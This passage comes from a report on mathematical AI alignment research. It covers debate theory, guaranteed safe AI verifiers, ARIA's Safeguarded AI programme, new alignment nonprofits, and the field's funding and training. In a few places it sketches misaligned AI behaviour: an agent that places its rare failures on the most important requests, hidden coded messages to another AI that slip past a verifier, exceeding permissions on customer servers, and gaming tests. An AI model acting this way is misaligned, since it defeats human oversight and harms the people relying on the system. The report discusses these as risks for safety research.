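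Even with enough exploration, training may not reach the safe equilibrium. Suppose Alice chooses a number x and Bob a number y, and she receives xy from him. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. They start at x = 1 and y = 0, and at each step both change their own number by 0.1 times the slope of their own payoff. They spiral away from the equilibrium, and after 500 steps they are about 12 times as far from it as at the start. Other update rules do settle at zero in this game, but convergence proofs do not cover neural networks. Resolution therefore wants to combine learning theory with game theory to find out which equilibria training can reach.

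Irving and colleagues described a similar risk in 2018. Debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments because they no longer meet any, and then lose when such arguments reappear. Irving now hopes that a model close enough to good behaviour will be drawn towards it as it helps to supervise its own training. He also thinks the model could be drawn towards bad behaviour instead, or that some training methods may have no good equilibrium.

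If training does converge, the guarantee will usually allow a small error rate. Suppose an agent behaves badly in 0.01% of cases and handles a million requests a day. If its 100 daily failures are spread at random, most may be harmless, but a capable agent that wanted to cause harm could choose to fail on the 100 most important requests. UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed, so a low average error rate is not enough for safety.

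Debate can cause harm even when the debaters are honest. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that honest debaters who follow the rules may still disclose unwanted information through the transcript.

### What experiments have tested

In a 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues tested whether the honest debater wins when the judge is weak but the debaters play well. They trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection using only a few pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels.

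| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to change digit | Honest wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The third column is the fairer comparison with random pixels, because the judge still chooses among all ten digits and any wrong choice counts as a win for the liar. In the last column, the judge only compares the two digits the debaters claim. Committing to an answer makes lying harder, as the theory suggests. But the debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not test whether training produces honest debaters. The debaters also could not lie about the pixels they revealed.

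Barnes and Christiano's experiments were a harder test because their debaters could make up arguments. The two researchers looked for strategies that defeated the honest side, and so discovered obfuscated arguments. An experiment that only measured average accuracy might have missed these arguments if few debaters had used them.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated in free text before human judges who had limited access to the source material. Debaters could quote the material. Judges gave probabilities, so they could report low confidence if they learned little from a confusing debate. This setup is a reasonable way to imitate an AI that knows more than its judge. But a debater who has read the source can often expose a lie with a quotation, whereas the obfuscation problem arises when nobody can find the error.

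Researchers have also used language models as both debaters and judges. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on prover-estimator debate, these studies show some signs that debate improves accuracy on standard datasets. However, Irving said in 2026 that models become less accurate after a couple of turns of arguing back and forth, while people can exchange dozens or hundreds of points. The prime-counting example takes 20 rounds, so current models may be too weak to show how debate would work between superhuman ones.

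None of these experiments measured the stability of an argument or compared how much computation the honest and dishonest sides needed, although the theorems depend on both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that future experiments let the prover choose which subclaim to pursue and reward it for predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. They also recommend training the debaters towards the equilibrium in their theorem, where the prover commits first and the estimator responds.

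## Proving that an AI's actions are safe: world models, specifications and verifiers

In guaranteed safe AI, a checker checks each action before the AI takes it, and allows the action only with a proof that it is acceptable or a bound on the probability that it is not. Unlike theorems about debate, which help developers only if training brings a model to the honest equilibrium, this approach assumes nothing about how developers built the AI or what its goals are.

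*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts that such a system needs besides the AI. A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and outsiders can check the certificate. The 17 contributors include Stuart Russell of CHAI and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

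Some proponents of safety proofs compare current AI to early bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% a decade. They also think that modelling an AI's surroundings may be easier than understanding the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

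### A battery on an island grid

Suppose an AI controls a large battery that steadies an island's electricity supply. The supply should alternate at 50 hertz, and a large deviation damages equipment. Let x be the current deviation in hertz, u the change that the battery makes over the next second, and d the change from everything else, such as clouds passing over solar panels. The world model is

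next x = x + u + d

Here u can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, and d anything from −0.1 to 0.1. The model assigns no probabilities to the values of d, much as Kosoy's credal sets leave parts of the world unspecified. The specification requires x to stay between −0.5 and 0.5 at all times.

The verifier passes an action only if x + u is between −0.4 and 0.4, because then no allowed value of d can push the deviation past 0.5. If x is 0.35 and the AI proposes to sell power by discharging the battery, with u = 0.1, the deviation could reach 0.55. The verifier blocks this action, and a simple backup controller charges the battery instead. The backup always has an acceptable action, since even at x = 0.5 it can choose u = −0.1. So in the model, a frequency that starts within the limits always stays within them.

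This proof covers every possible sequence of disturbances, including untested ones, and it would hold even if the AI were trying to cause a blackout. But it assumes d never exceeds 0.1, the frequency meter is accurate and the battery responds as expected. The model also leaves out the battery's charge, although an empty battery cannot raise the frequency. If the engineers add the charge to the model, the proof fails, because a d of −0.1 every second would eventually drain any battery. They can restore the proof only by assuming a limit on how long a shortage lasts.

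### How strict each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds |
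| Specification | None | Handwritten rules for a few properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated tests that also examine the AI's internal states | A proof short enough for people to read |

One system can mix levels, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of its users. For strong guarantees, the verifier must at least be able to calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not covered. A sound upper limit on the probability of failure is better, and a proof that failure is impossible in the model is a special case.

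The proposed applications range from translating code between programming languages to stabilising the climate. The specification for a translation can be that the new program does the same thing as the old one. Stabilising the climate would require modelling the whole system under each possible intervention and defining what counts as a healthy ecosystem.

### Errors in the world model

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, urges extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. For example, he notes that the engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander could guarantee that its onboard software would run correctly, but not that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not make the software fail.

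Nora Ammann, who contributed to the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and that may be enough to prove that a machine is safe. Engineers can model people in the same way, by listing the actions they might take without predicting which one they will choose.

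The model has to be broad enough to include what really happens but narrow enough for a proof to exist. If the island's engineers are unsure about d and widen its range to ±0.25, disturbances can exceed the 0.2 a second that the battery can correct. No controller can then meet the specification in the model, so the verifier has nothing to certify.

Ammann also points to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the paddle's soft rubber was hard to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error limit. The robot is therefore evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they can support a guarantee.

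A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup when the two differ. This helps if the first error is small. On the island, a disturbance of 0.15 would show that the model was wrong, but if x + u was already 0.4, the frequency would exceed its limit in the same second. The engineers would need a wider margin, which would again rule out some useful actions.

The verifier also cannot detect effects that the model leaves out. Critics worry that a very capable AI could hide something dangerous in outputs that pass every check. For instance, the island's AI could send coded messages to another AI by slightly varying how it charges the battery, and the verifier would miss them because the model covers only the frequency.

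Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that their own makes its assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. Even if an AI can have such a model, people might be unable to read or check it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach among its priorities and describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still "challenging to construct".

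### Specifying harm

The island's specification is a single inequality and does not cover everything residents care about. If the AI could also disconnect customers, it could keep the frequency within limits by cutting off the hospital.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Any simpler measure of harm is subject to Goodhart's law, and learning the specification from people's behaviour raises the problems of theoretical reward learning again.

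A commenter on *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, drawing on experience in cryptography, fears that researchers will prove a design safe and then discover a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "safe". The commenter says such mistakes happen often in cryptography, where "secure" is a much narrower idea than "harmless".

The proponents' most convincing reply is to start with properties that are easy to define. Engineers could prove that a DNA synthesis machine will not produce any pathogen on a given list. That is much easier than judging whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous, which requires a model of how molecular structure causes disease. Specifying the behaviour of a whole system instead of each component can also help. Engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car without defining what it means for the car's vision network to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

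For broader specifications, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to suggest definitions, criticise them and find cases where two definitions conflict. People would still have to choose between the definitions. The 2024 paper says that society should ideally set the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation, which no verifier can replace.

### Error rates and the cost of proof

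Even with a good model and a clear specification, the numbers may be out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the island's model has a one in a million chance of being wrong in any second. The guarantee is then 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and only about 7% for a month. A 99% guarantee for a year requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one error a century. By the 3/p rule for testing, the engineers would need almost 300 years of error-free records to be 95% confident of this from observation alone. They could need a shorter record if they had physical reasons for the limit on d, but the proof provides no evidence that the model is right.

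Guarantees that cover a shorter period are easier to obtain. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier checks only that a more cautious backup could still recover the system after the next couple of steps, rather than that the main controller is safe indefinitely. This suits a power grid, where the backup can take over at any moment. It is less suitable for advice or scientific research, because an AI's output may have consequences years later that no backup can undo.

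Finding a proof can also take too much computation. The battery example has only one variable. If a larger grid had 50, and the verifier divided the range of each into ten intervals, it would have to check 10⁵⁰ combinations. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann accepts that nobody may be able to find an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and proposes using neural certificates instead.

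A certificate of this kind generalises the Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as a system settles down, much as energy does. For example, if a controller always shrinks the deviation from x to 0.8x, then x² falls by 36% at every step, which proves that x approaches zero. For a complicated system, an AI can train a neural network to serve as this quantity. The checker then only has to confirm that the quantity falls wherever it should, or return a counterexample. Checking takes much less computation than searching, though it may still be hard for a large network.

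Proponents' main answer to the effort that proofs require is to have AI systems write them. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) points out that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, so people can use a proof from an AI they do not trust once a program has checked it. The checking program can be a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training one model to translate published mathematics into formal statements and another to prove them. Each successful proof would provide training data for both. The prover would be given only mathematics and computer science, and its only action would be to add facts to a formal library.

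AI systems can now do research mathematics, so this reply is stronger than it was in 2024. It answers the objection about how much work proofs take, but not the one about ε. Easier proofs let engineers verify larger models, but don't show that those models are true. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine closely.

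Some sympathetic researchers think the field has promised too much. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing library, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he likes formal verification and wants a variety of approaches, but that many papers substantially over-claim.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple designed the largest test of these ideas, a £59 million programme at ARIA. Its central product was to be a gatekeeper, which ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* describes as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the programme would end with a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. The system had to perform better and be more robust than existing operations, in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA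 hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

The programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page records how its three technical areas have changed:

| Original area | Original purpose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | Mathematical languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | ARIA widened its scope and renamed it Tooling |
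| 2. Machine learning | A nonprofit would receive £18 million to develop the AI capabilities that the gatekeeper needed | ARIA cancelled it in late 2025 and moved the money to Tooling |
| 3. Applications | Teams would use the gatekeeper in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials | ARIA dropped the second phase in 2026 and turned to cybersecurity |

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains the first change. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought AI companies would soon develop most of the necessary capabilities anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably select no team, and ARIA stopped the competition.

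The second change affects the original argument more. ARIA had wanted to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That argument depended partly on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. By May 2026 Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

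The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) mentions nine application teams that were to develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA is letting existing projects finish. One of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 industry professionals and built mathematical models of the industry's processes. This work is useful preparation, but it doesn't yet provide a guarantee about an AI in use.

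ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. It is still inviting proposals, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page lists funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with the next deadline on 31 October 2026. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks what they build.

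Some of the objections to guaranteed safe AI do not apply to software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Cybersecurity Solicitation* argues that attacks through a network can only exploit how code behaves on hardware, which limits the possible routes of attack. Formally verified software has also withstood sustained attacks by experts, including on a helicopter that carries a crew, in a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran about a decade ago. However, attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Success in cybersecurity, such as proving that a firewall works, would also tell us little about whether a gatekeeper could contain a general-purpose AI.

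ARIA also funds 15 smaller projects, called opportunity seeds, with up to £500,000 each. Joar Skalse, who led the 2024 paper with Dalrymple, is investigating whether language models can produce very large expert systems, which are programs that reason from explicit logical rules. If they can, people might be able to inspect a world model rule by rule. Mike Dodds and Ledah Casburn, at the company Galois, are building FV-Spec, a large benchmark for the formal verification of software. Benchmarks like this could help train and test the AI systems that are meant to write the proofs. Two other seeds support Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and Timaeus's work on singular learning theory. ARIA lists all 15 seeds as active and gives no results for them.

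The revised programme relies on AI agents to build models, write specifications and search for proofs. A small checker can reject an invalid proof, but not a misleading specification that people have approved. Ammann's list of open questions for the programme therefore includes how reliable and aligned these agents need to be, and whether developers will still be able to steer frontier models through 2030.

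## Who does the work, who pays, and how it differs from applied research and commercial courses

ARIA, a public agency, could redirect its £59 million programme because it alone controls the money. Most of the other agendas developed in small groups that depend on donors. Resolution's founders think that none of the alignment theory nonprofits has yet changed how companies train their largest models, and that doing so would take engineering on a scale that small organisations find hard. They decided to merge two of the groups and look for a much larger budget.

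### Two teams become one organisation

Geoffrey Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came to Resolution from UK AISI, where the alignment team had worked on safety cases based on debate. Daniel Murfet came with Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. Murfet had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The main office is in Berkeley, and some researchers work from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

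The founders describe the structure as federated. A handful of research directors report to Irving, but each runs a division with wide freedom to choose its problems, staff and working culture. Possible divisions include scalable oversight, learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory (which covers agent foundations) and personas (the characters a language model can adopt). The final list depends on which directors join.

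The main argument for a single organisation is that ideas would move faster between fields. If superintelligence is three years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so six times before it arrives, while colleagues who meet every week will do so about 150 times. A large organisation can also spread the cost of security over many projects, which matters because AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with groups that can't protect them.

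The founders chose not to join an AI company, although doing so would have solved the problem of access, partly because they may find only obstacles to alignment and expect it to be easier to say so loudly from outside. They also think that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that they would have been drawn into urgent work on current models. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also welcomes the new organisation's freedom to raise the alarm about companies like his.

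Resolution was approaching 30 staff by early August, according to its recruiting notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Some of those staff came from its merger with Timaeus, and its target is 40 to 80. It was also looking for a chief operating officer to help raise about ten times as much money. It has since begun recruiting for a philosophy team, and its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* invites applicants from philosophy, cognitive science, psychology, mathematics and machine learning.

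Another new nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), takes cryptography as its model. Its founders, some of them cryptographers, have experience turning vague ideas into precise definitions and then inventing mechanisms that meet them. They want to do the same for AI safety, and to learn which guarantees still hold when people combine several systems. For example, suppose one AI assistant can read customer records but cannot send messages, and another can send messages but cannot read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if the first can pass text to the second. RESI accepts that testing is crucial for finding failures, but argues that testing cannot show that an important class of failures is absent.

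### One large grant and a small circle of funders

Resolution's $160 million comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Resolution will receive a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The funding was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. It will pay for staff, the use of AI models in research, and chips to run small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution does not plan any large training runs. It will pass on a small part of the base to other researchers and to services the field shares.

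Resolution's $160 million grant is very large for the field. It is about 400 times what CORAL spent in a year, which was about $400,000. In 2024 Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of such work, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects, according to an analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Resolution's grant equals more than 13 years of funding at that rate.

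Resolution's base funding could still run out fairly soon. If Resolution employed 60 people at an average cost of $500,000 a year each, including overheads, it would spend $30 million a year on staff, and the base funding would last 3.6 years with nothing left for computing. The founders originally hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and then at least ten times as much if they could show that AI systems were speeding up their research.

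The other large source of money was the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. More backers, including Microsoft and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, had brought the total to £27 million by February 2026, the date given in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Resolution puts the fund at £30 million, as does MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile of the co-founder who led its strategy and operations. UK AISI says only that it awarded more than £27 million.

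UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, about one in 13 of the original applications. The average grant was about £450,000, enough to support a small academic team for a few years.

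In February UK AISI promised that applications for a second round would open in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. UK AISI does expect to offer other academic grants. Several people who ran the first round had left for Resolution by then, though UK AISI does not give this as the reason. The change leaves academics without the field's main open competition this year, and Resolution's small regranting budget is unlikely to replace it.

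The field depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. For now it is Resolution's only funder, and it also supports research on assistance games. It paid for Arb Research's survey of the number of researchers in the field, and it is the main funder of the publication Transformer, which analysed its spending. Arb Research and Transformer both disclose this funding. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, many researchers and the people who report on them would lose money at the same time.

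Simplex is an exception because it has less need to apply for grants. Its team works within the Astera Institute, a private research organisation, and leads the safety part of a programme on neuroscience and AI. Astera Institute's *Research Scientist* puts the institute's endowment at more than $3 billion. Simplex still depends on Astera continuing to want the work.

AI companies are another source of money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all back the Alignment Project. Resolution expects that far more may come from the OpenAI Foundation, and from donors who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. That money would make researchers less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but it could make it awkward to publish evidence that the companies should slow down, because donors whose wealth is in the companies' shares would lose money if people acted on that evidence.

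The same people also appear in several roles. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, to its board and to the committee that oversees safety practices across OpenAI. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is an expert adviser to the Alignment Project. So is Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero received one of the project's grants. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when so few people know the subject, and UK AISI names its advisers and backers openly. Still, several endorsements from this circle should carry less weight than the same number from people without these ties.

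### How applied safety research differs

The largest branch of applied safety research is what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model to improve its outputs. In 2025 Arb estimated that more than 500 full-time staff did this, mostly in the teams that turn a newly trained language model into a product. Shallow Review estimated that one to ten worked on natural abstractions. Both figures are rough, because Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry in their survey, and they qualified the larger number with "in some sense". Their count also predates Resolution.

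Suppose the company in the server example learned that its AI system was exceeding its permissions on customers' machines. An applied team would build simulated servers with years of logs and might find violations in 40 of 1,000 jobs. It would retrain the system on some of these servers, test it on others, and perhaps report a fall to 2 in 1,000. The company could use the result within weeks. However, it would still not know which other differences between simulated and real servers might trigger the same behaviour, and its engineers could test only the differences they thought of.

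ARC would instead try to calculate the chance of a violation from the system's weights. A researcher in singular learning theory might ask which training data would make the network learn the unconditional rule. If either approach succeeded, the answer might cover conditions nobody had thought to test, but at present neither could give the company anything to install.

| | Applied safety research | Mathematical alignment research |
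|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How does this model misbehave, and what reduces it? | What would justify confidence in systems that nobody has tested or built? |
| Object studied | Models in use or close to release | Ideal agents, games, and mostly small or random networks |
| Output | Training methods, monitors and test results | Definitions, theorems, obstacles and some algorithms |
| Test of success | Measured failures become rarer | The proof is correct, and its assumptions hold for a real system |
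| Time to a usable result | Often weeks or months | Years so far, with no assurance of success |

Success is much easier to recognise in applied research. A drop from 40 failures to 2 is easy to see, although the model may only have learned to recognise the test. In theoretical work, a program can check a proof, but there is no standard way to measure how closely the proof's assumptions match a trained network. A theoretical group can therefore work for years in a direction that turns out to be useless. ARC is trying to get clearer feedback through its public contest and its AlgZoo networks, which test whether an estimator beats sampling.

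The times also vary widely within the mathematical column. Logical induction is still far too slow to use ten years after its publication, while Timaeus had a working method for debiasing reward models three years after it started.

Applied researchers often answer that they can learn by trial and error. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says his team can improve its safeguards step by step as the models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and expected current methods to be enough. David Dalrymple, who designed ARIA's programme, has lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. Resolution calls most of the companies' methods reactive. It accepts that they work but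 says they give developers little idea of when they will fail.

Some applied researchers also plan for the worst case. Arb's survey records whether each agenda aims at the average case, a pessimistic case or the worst case. Iterative alignment aims at the average case, while agent foundations, ARC's estimators and Kosoy's agenda aim at the worst. AI control, which is applied engineering, also aims at the worst case. Its researchers assume that a model is trying to defeat their safeguards, and look for ways to get useful work from it anyway.

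### Work that crosses the line

Some people do both mathematical and applied research. Resolution credits Irving with an important early role in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. RLHF is now the main technique for aligning chatbots. Irving also worked on the theorems about debate. The Minecraft assistant and the debiased reward model also use mathematical ideas in trained systems.

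Mathematical researchers could test their methods on "model organisms", a tool from applied research. The name comes from the fruit flies and other species that biologists study because they are convenient. Applied researchers deliberately produce a misaligned model in a simple setting, then test whether a proposed method detects or removes the fault. Because they know what is wrong with the model, they can measure success directly. ARC, for example, could try to predict how often such a model misbehaves on inputs that the model's developers had kept secret. This test would be closer to the server example than tests on random networks are.

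Several of the Alignment Project's grants also combine the two. In one, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing Energy Conserving Descent, a training method Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. The method is designed so that its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, whereas it is hard to predict which solution an ordinary training run will reach. If this holds for large networks, it could narrow the gap between real training and singular learning theory. The researchers will also try to steer training towards aligned solutions when a misaligned one is simpler.

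LawZero is using its grant to develop Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to act as little like an agent as possible. A third project brings in economists, including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT. They study how incentives and information affect an AI system's behaviour, and whether designers should make it forget some of what it learns, an option economists don't have when they study people.

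### How researchers enter the field

Resolution hires experienced researchers and does not currently plan to train people who need close mentoring. Its founders admit that this could hurt newcomers, because the new organisation competes for senior people who might otherwise mentor them.

ARC recruits partly by offering visiting positions of one to three months as a trial. It expects to invite between a third and a half of the visitors to stay, according to *Researcher (expression of interest)*. Applicants can go straight to a permanent job only if they have a research record that ARC can easily judge. Most salaries are between $150,000 and $400,000.

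Iliad, which calls itself an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, offers the most specialised training. Its *Announcing* (2026) describes its courses for the second half of the year. The Intensive is a broad, taught introduction to technical alignment, and the Fellowship offers mentored research.

| | Intensive | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three weeks in August; four weeks in September, October and November | Three months, from 7 September to 4 December |
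| Place | Berkeley or London | London |
| Support for travel and housing | $5,000 in total | $6,000 a month |
| Main activity | Lectures and other teaching | A research project with a mentor |

Iliad selects people for both by its estimate of their mathematical strength. The application also asks why they are applying, what their career plans are and what difficult mathematics they have encountered. Selecting for mathematical strength is sensible because participants will need to follow proofs about credal sets or free energy in the second week. It may work less well for finding people who choose good definitions or notice when a correct theorem is irrelevant to a real system.

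The allowance, about $18,000 over three months, lets people without savings take the courses, but it is not a salary. Iliad can write a letter of invitation for participants from abroad but cannot provide a visa.

Iliad's annual conference, which began in 2024, is for people who already work on the subject or want to. Iliad planned the third one for 150 to 200 people over five days in Berkeley in August 2026, according to its invitation, *Announcing*. Tickets were free, and Iliad offered need-based help with travel and accommodation. Participants propose and lead the sessions. The topics include most of the agendas in this field, among them agent foundations, singular learning theory, computational mechanics, causal incentives and debate, so the conference is one of the few places where their researchers regularly meet. The August Intensive started at the same venue three days after the conference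 ended.

### Executive and commercial courses

Many business schools and training companies also teach AI, sometimes with "safety" or "responsible AI" in the course title. They mostly sell executive courses for managers who have to decide how a firm should use AI, and technical courses for programmers and analysts who want to build things with it. Prices and quality vary widely, but the typical course differs from Iliad's Intensive in most respects.

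| | Iliad Intensive | Typical executive course | Typical technical course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | People who may go on to alignment research | Managers and officials | Programmers and analysts |
| Entry | Estimated mathematical strength | Payment, sometimes with work experience | Payment and some programming |
| Who pays | Iliad offers $5,000 for travel and housing | The participant or an employer | The participant or an employer |
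| Syllabus | Technical alignment | Business strategy, case studies, law and risk | Training models and using current tools |
| Credential | None advertised | Certificate | Certificate |
| Research output | Preparation for research | None | Sometimes a practical project |

A hospital director deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system would learn more of use from an executive course than from a month on Löb's theorem. The course could teach her what to ask the seller, who is liable for mistakes and how to introduce the system to her staff. A programmer who needs to build a monitoring tool by the spring is better served by a technical course. Neither course prepares anyone to extend a regret bound or find the error in a proof about debate, and a certificate from either is weak evidence that its holder can.

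The difference is harder to see from outside, because a course provider can describe itself as an institute and a research group can run a summer school. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. **Who pays whom?** A research body pays its staff and often supports its trainees. A course provider earns its income from the people it teaches.
2. **What has it published that others can check?** A research body should be able to point to proofs, code or experiments. Brochures and lists of corporate clients don't count, and neither do summaries of other people's work.
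3. **How does it choose people?** Iliad looks for mathematical strength, and ARC may watch someone work for up to three months. A provider that admits almost anyone who pays is selling teaching, which may be excellent.
4. **Does it say what it has failed to do?** ARC recommends a former employee's criticisms to its readers, and MIRI has said publicly that much of its research failed. A course provider has little reason to advertise unsolved problems.

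Departments of the same university may give opposite answers. The computer scientists may prove theorems about assistance games while the business school sells a short course on AI strategy. Anyone considering a place should therefore put the questions to the department or programme offering it.

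## Whether theory can matter before superintelligence arrives

Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence is most likely to arrive in two to three years. Resolution is due to reach its planned size two years after its launch. If Irving is right, the world will need its results at about that time.

Forecasts like this are the starting point of the usual case against mathematical alignment research, which has three premises:

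1. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years.
2. Foundational mathematics usually takes decades.
3. Theorems about ideal agents may not apply to trained neural networks.

MIRI gave up most of its alignment research largely because progress was too slow for the time it expected to have.

### How strong the premises are

Irving's forecast depends on how soon AI systems become good at work that has no clear test of success. They already do well at work that has one, such as writing code that has to run correctly. He expects companies to extend this to planning and judgement by collecting training data for one kind of task after another. He accepts that this could take ten years, and he expects people to still be arguing about the date a week before someone trains a superintelligence. Kosoy said in an interview with Petillo that dangerous AI was probably multiple decades away, but language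 models then did little more than imitate human text, so her estimate counts for less now. The premise is only that superintelligence may come soon, and nobody has good grounds for ruling that out.

The claim that mathematics takes decades is truer of using results than of finding them. MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and published "Logical Induction" three years later, but nobody has yet found a practical use for logical inductors. Irving says the field is at most 25 years old and has explored only a few approaches, so some good results may still be easy to find.

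The gap between ideal agents and trained networks is the hardest of the three to dismiss. Kosoy concedes that nobody has a good theory of why deep learning works, but she suggests that developers could still reason by analogy. For example, Q-learning keeps a table of how much reward each action should eventually bring, and mathematicians have proved that it converges. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. In the same way, developers could copy the design of a toy learner that someone had proved to be aligned. Irving takes a similar hope from physics, because engineers can calculate how a steel beam bends without tracking its atoms. But the convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't cover deep Q-learning, so an analogy gives developers a design to try but no guarantee that it works.

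A commenter on *Returning to ARC* makes an objection that would apply even if superintelligence were a century away. Suppose a manager tells an employee to cut the stationery budget by a fifth, and he cancels the braille labels that a blind colleague needs. Whether he did what she intended depends on her purpose, what she had overlooked, the effect on other people, and whether he could have asked. The commenter doubts that "what the manager wanted" is a well-defined object. People can use formal tools to reason rigorously once they have a list of possible states, a specification and a definition of failure, but they can't use those tools to show that these are the right ones.

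This is a serious problem for any plan that needs a complete mathematical description of human wishes, such as Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation. It matters less for debate, which leaves the final judgement to people. Applied researchers also face it, because they have to decide which behaviour to reward.

### Reasons to work on theory anyway

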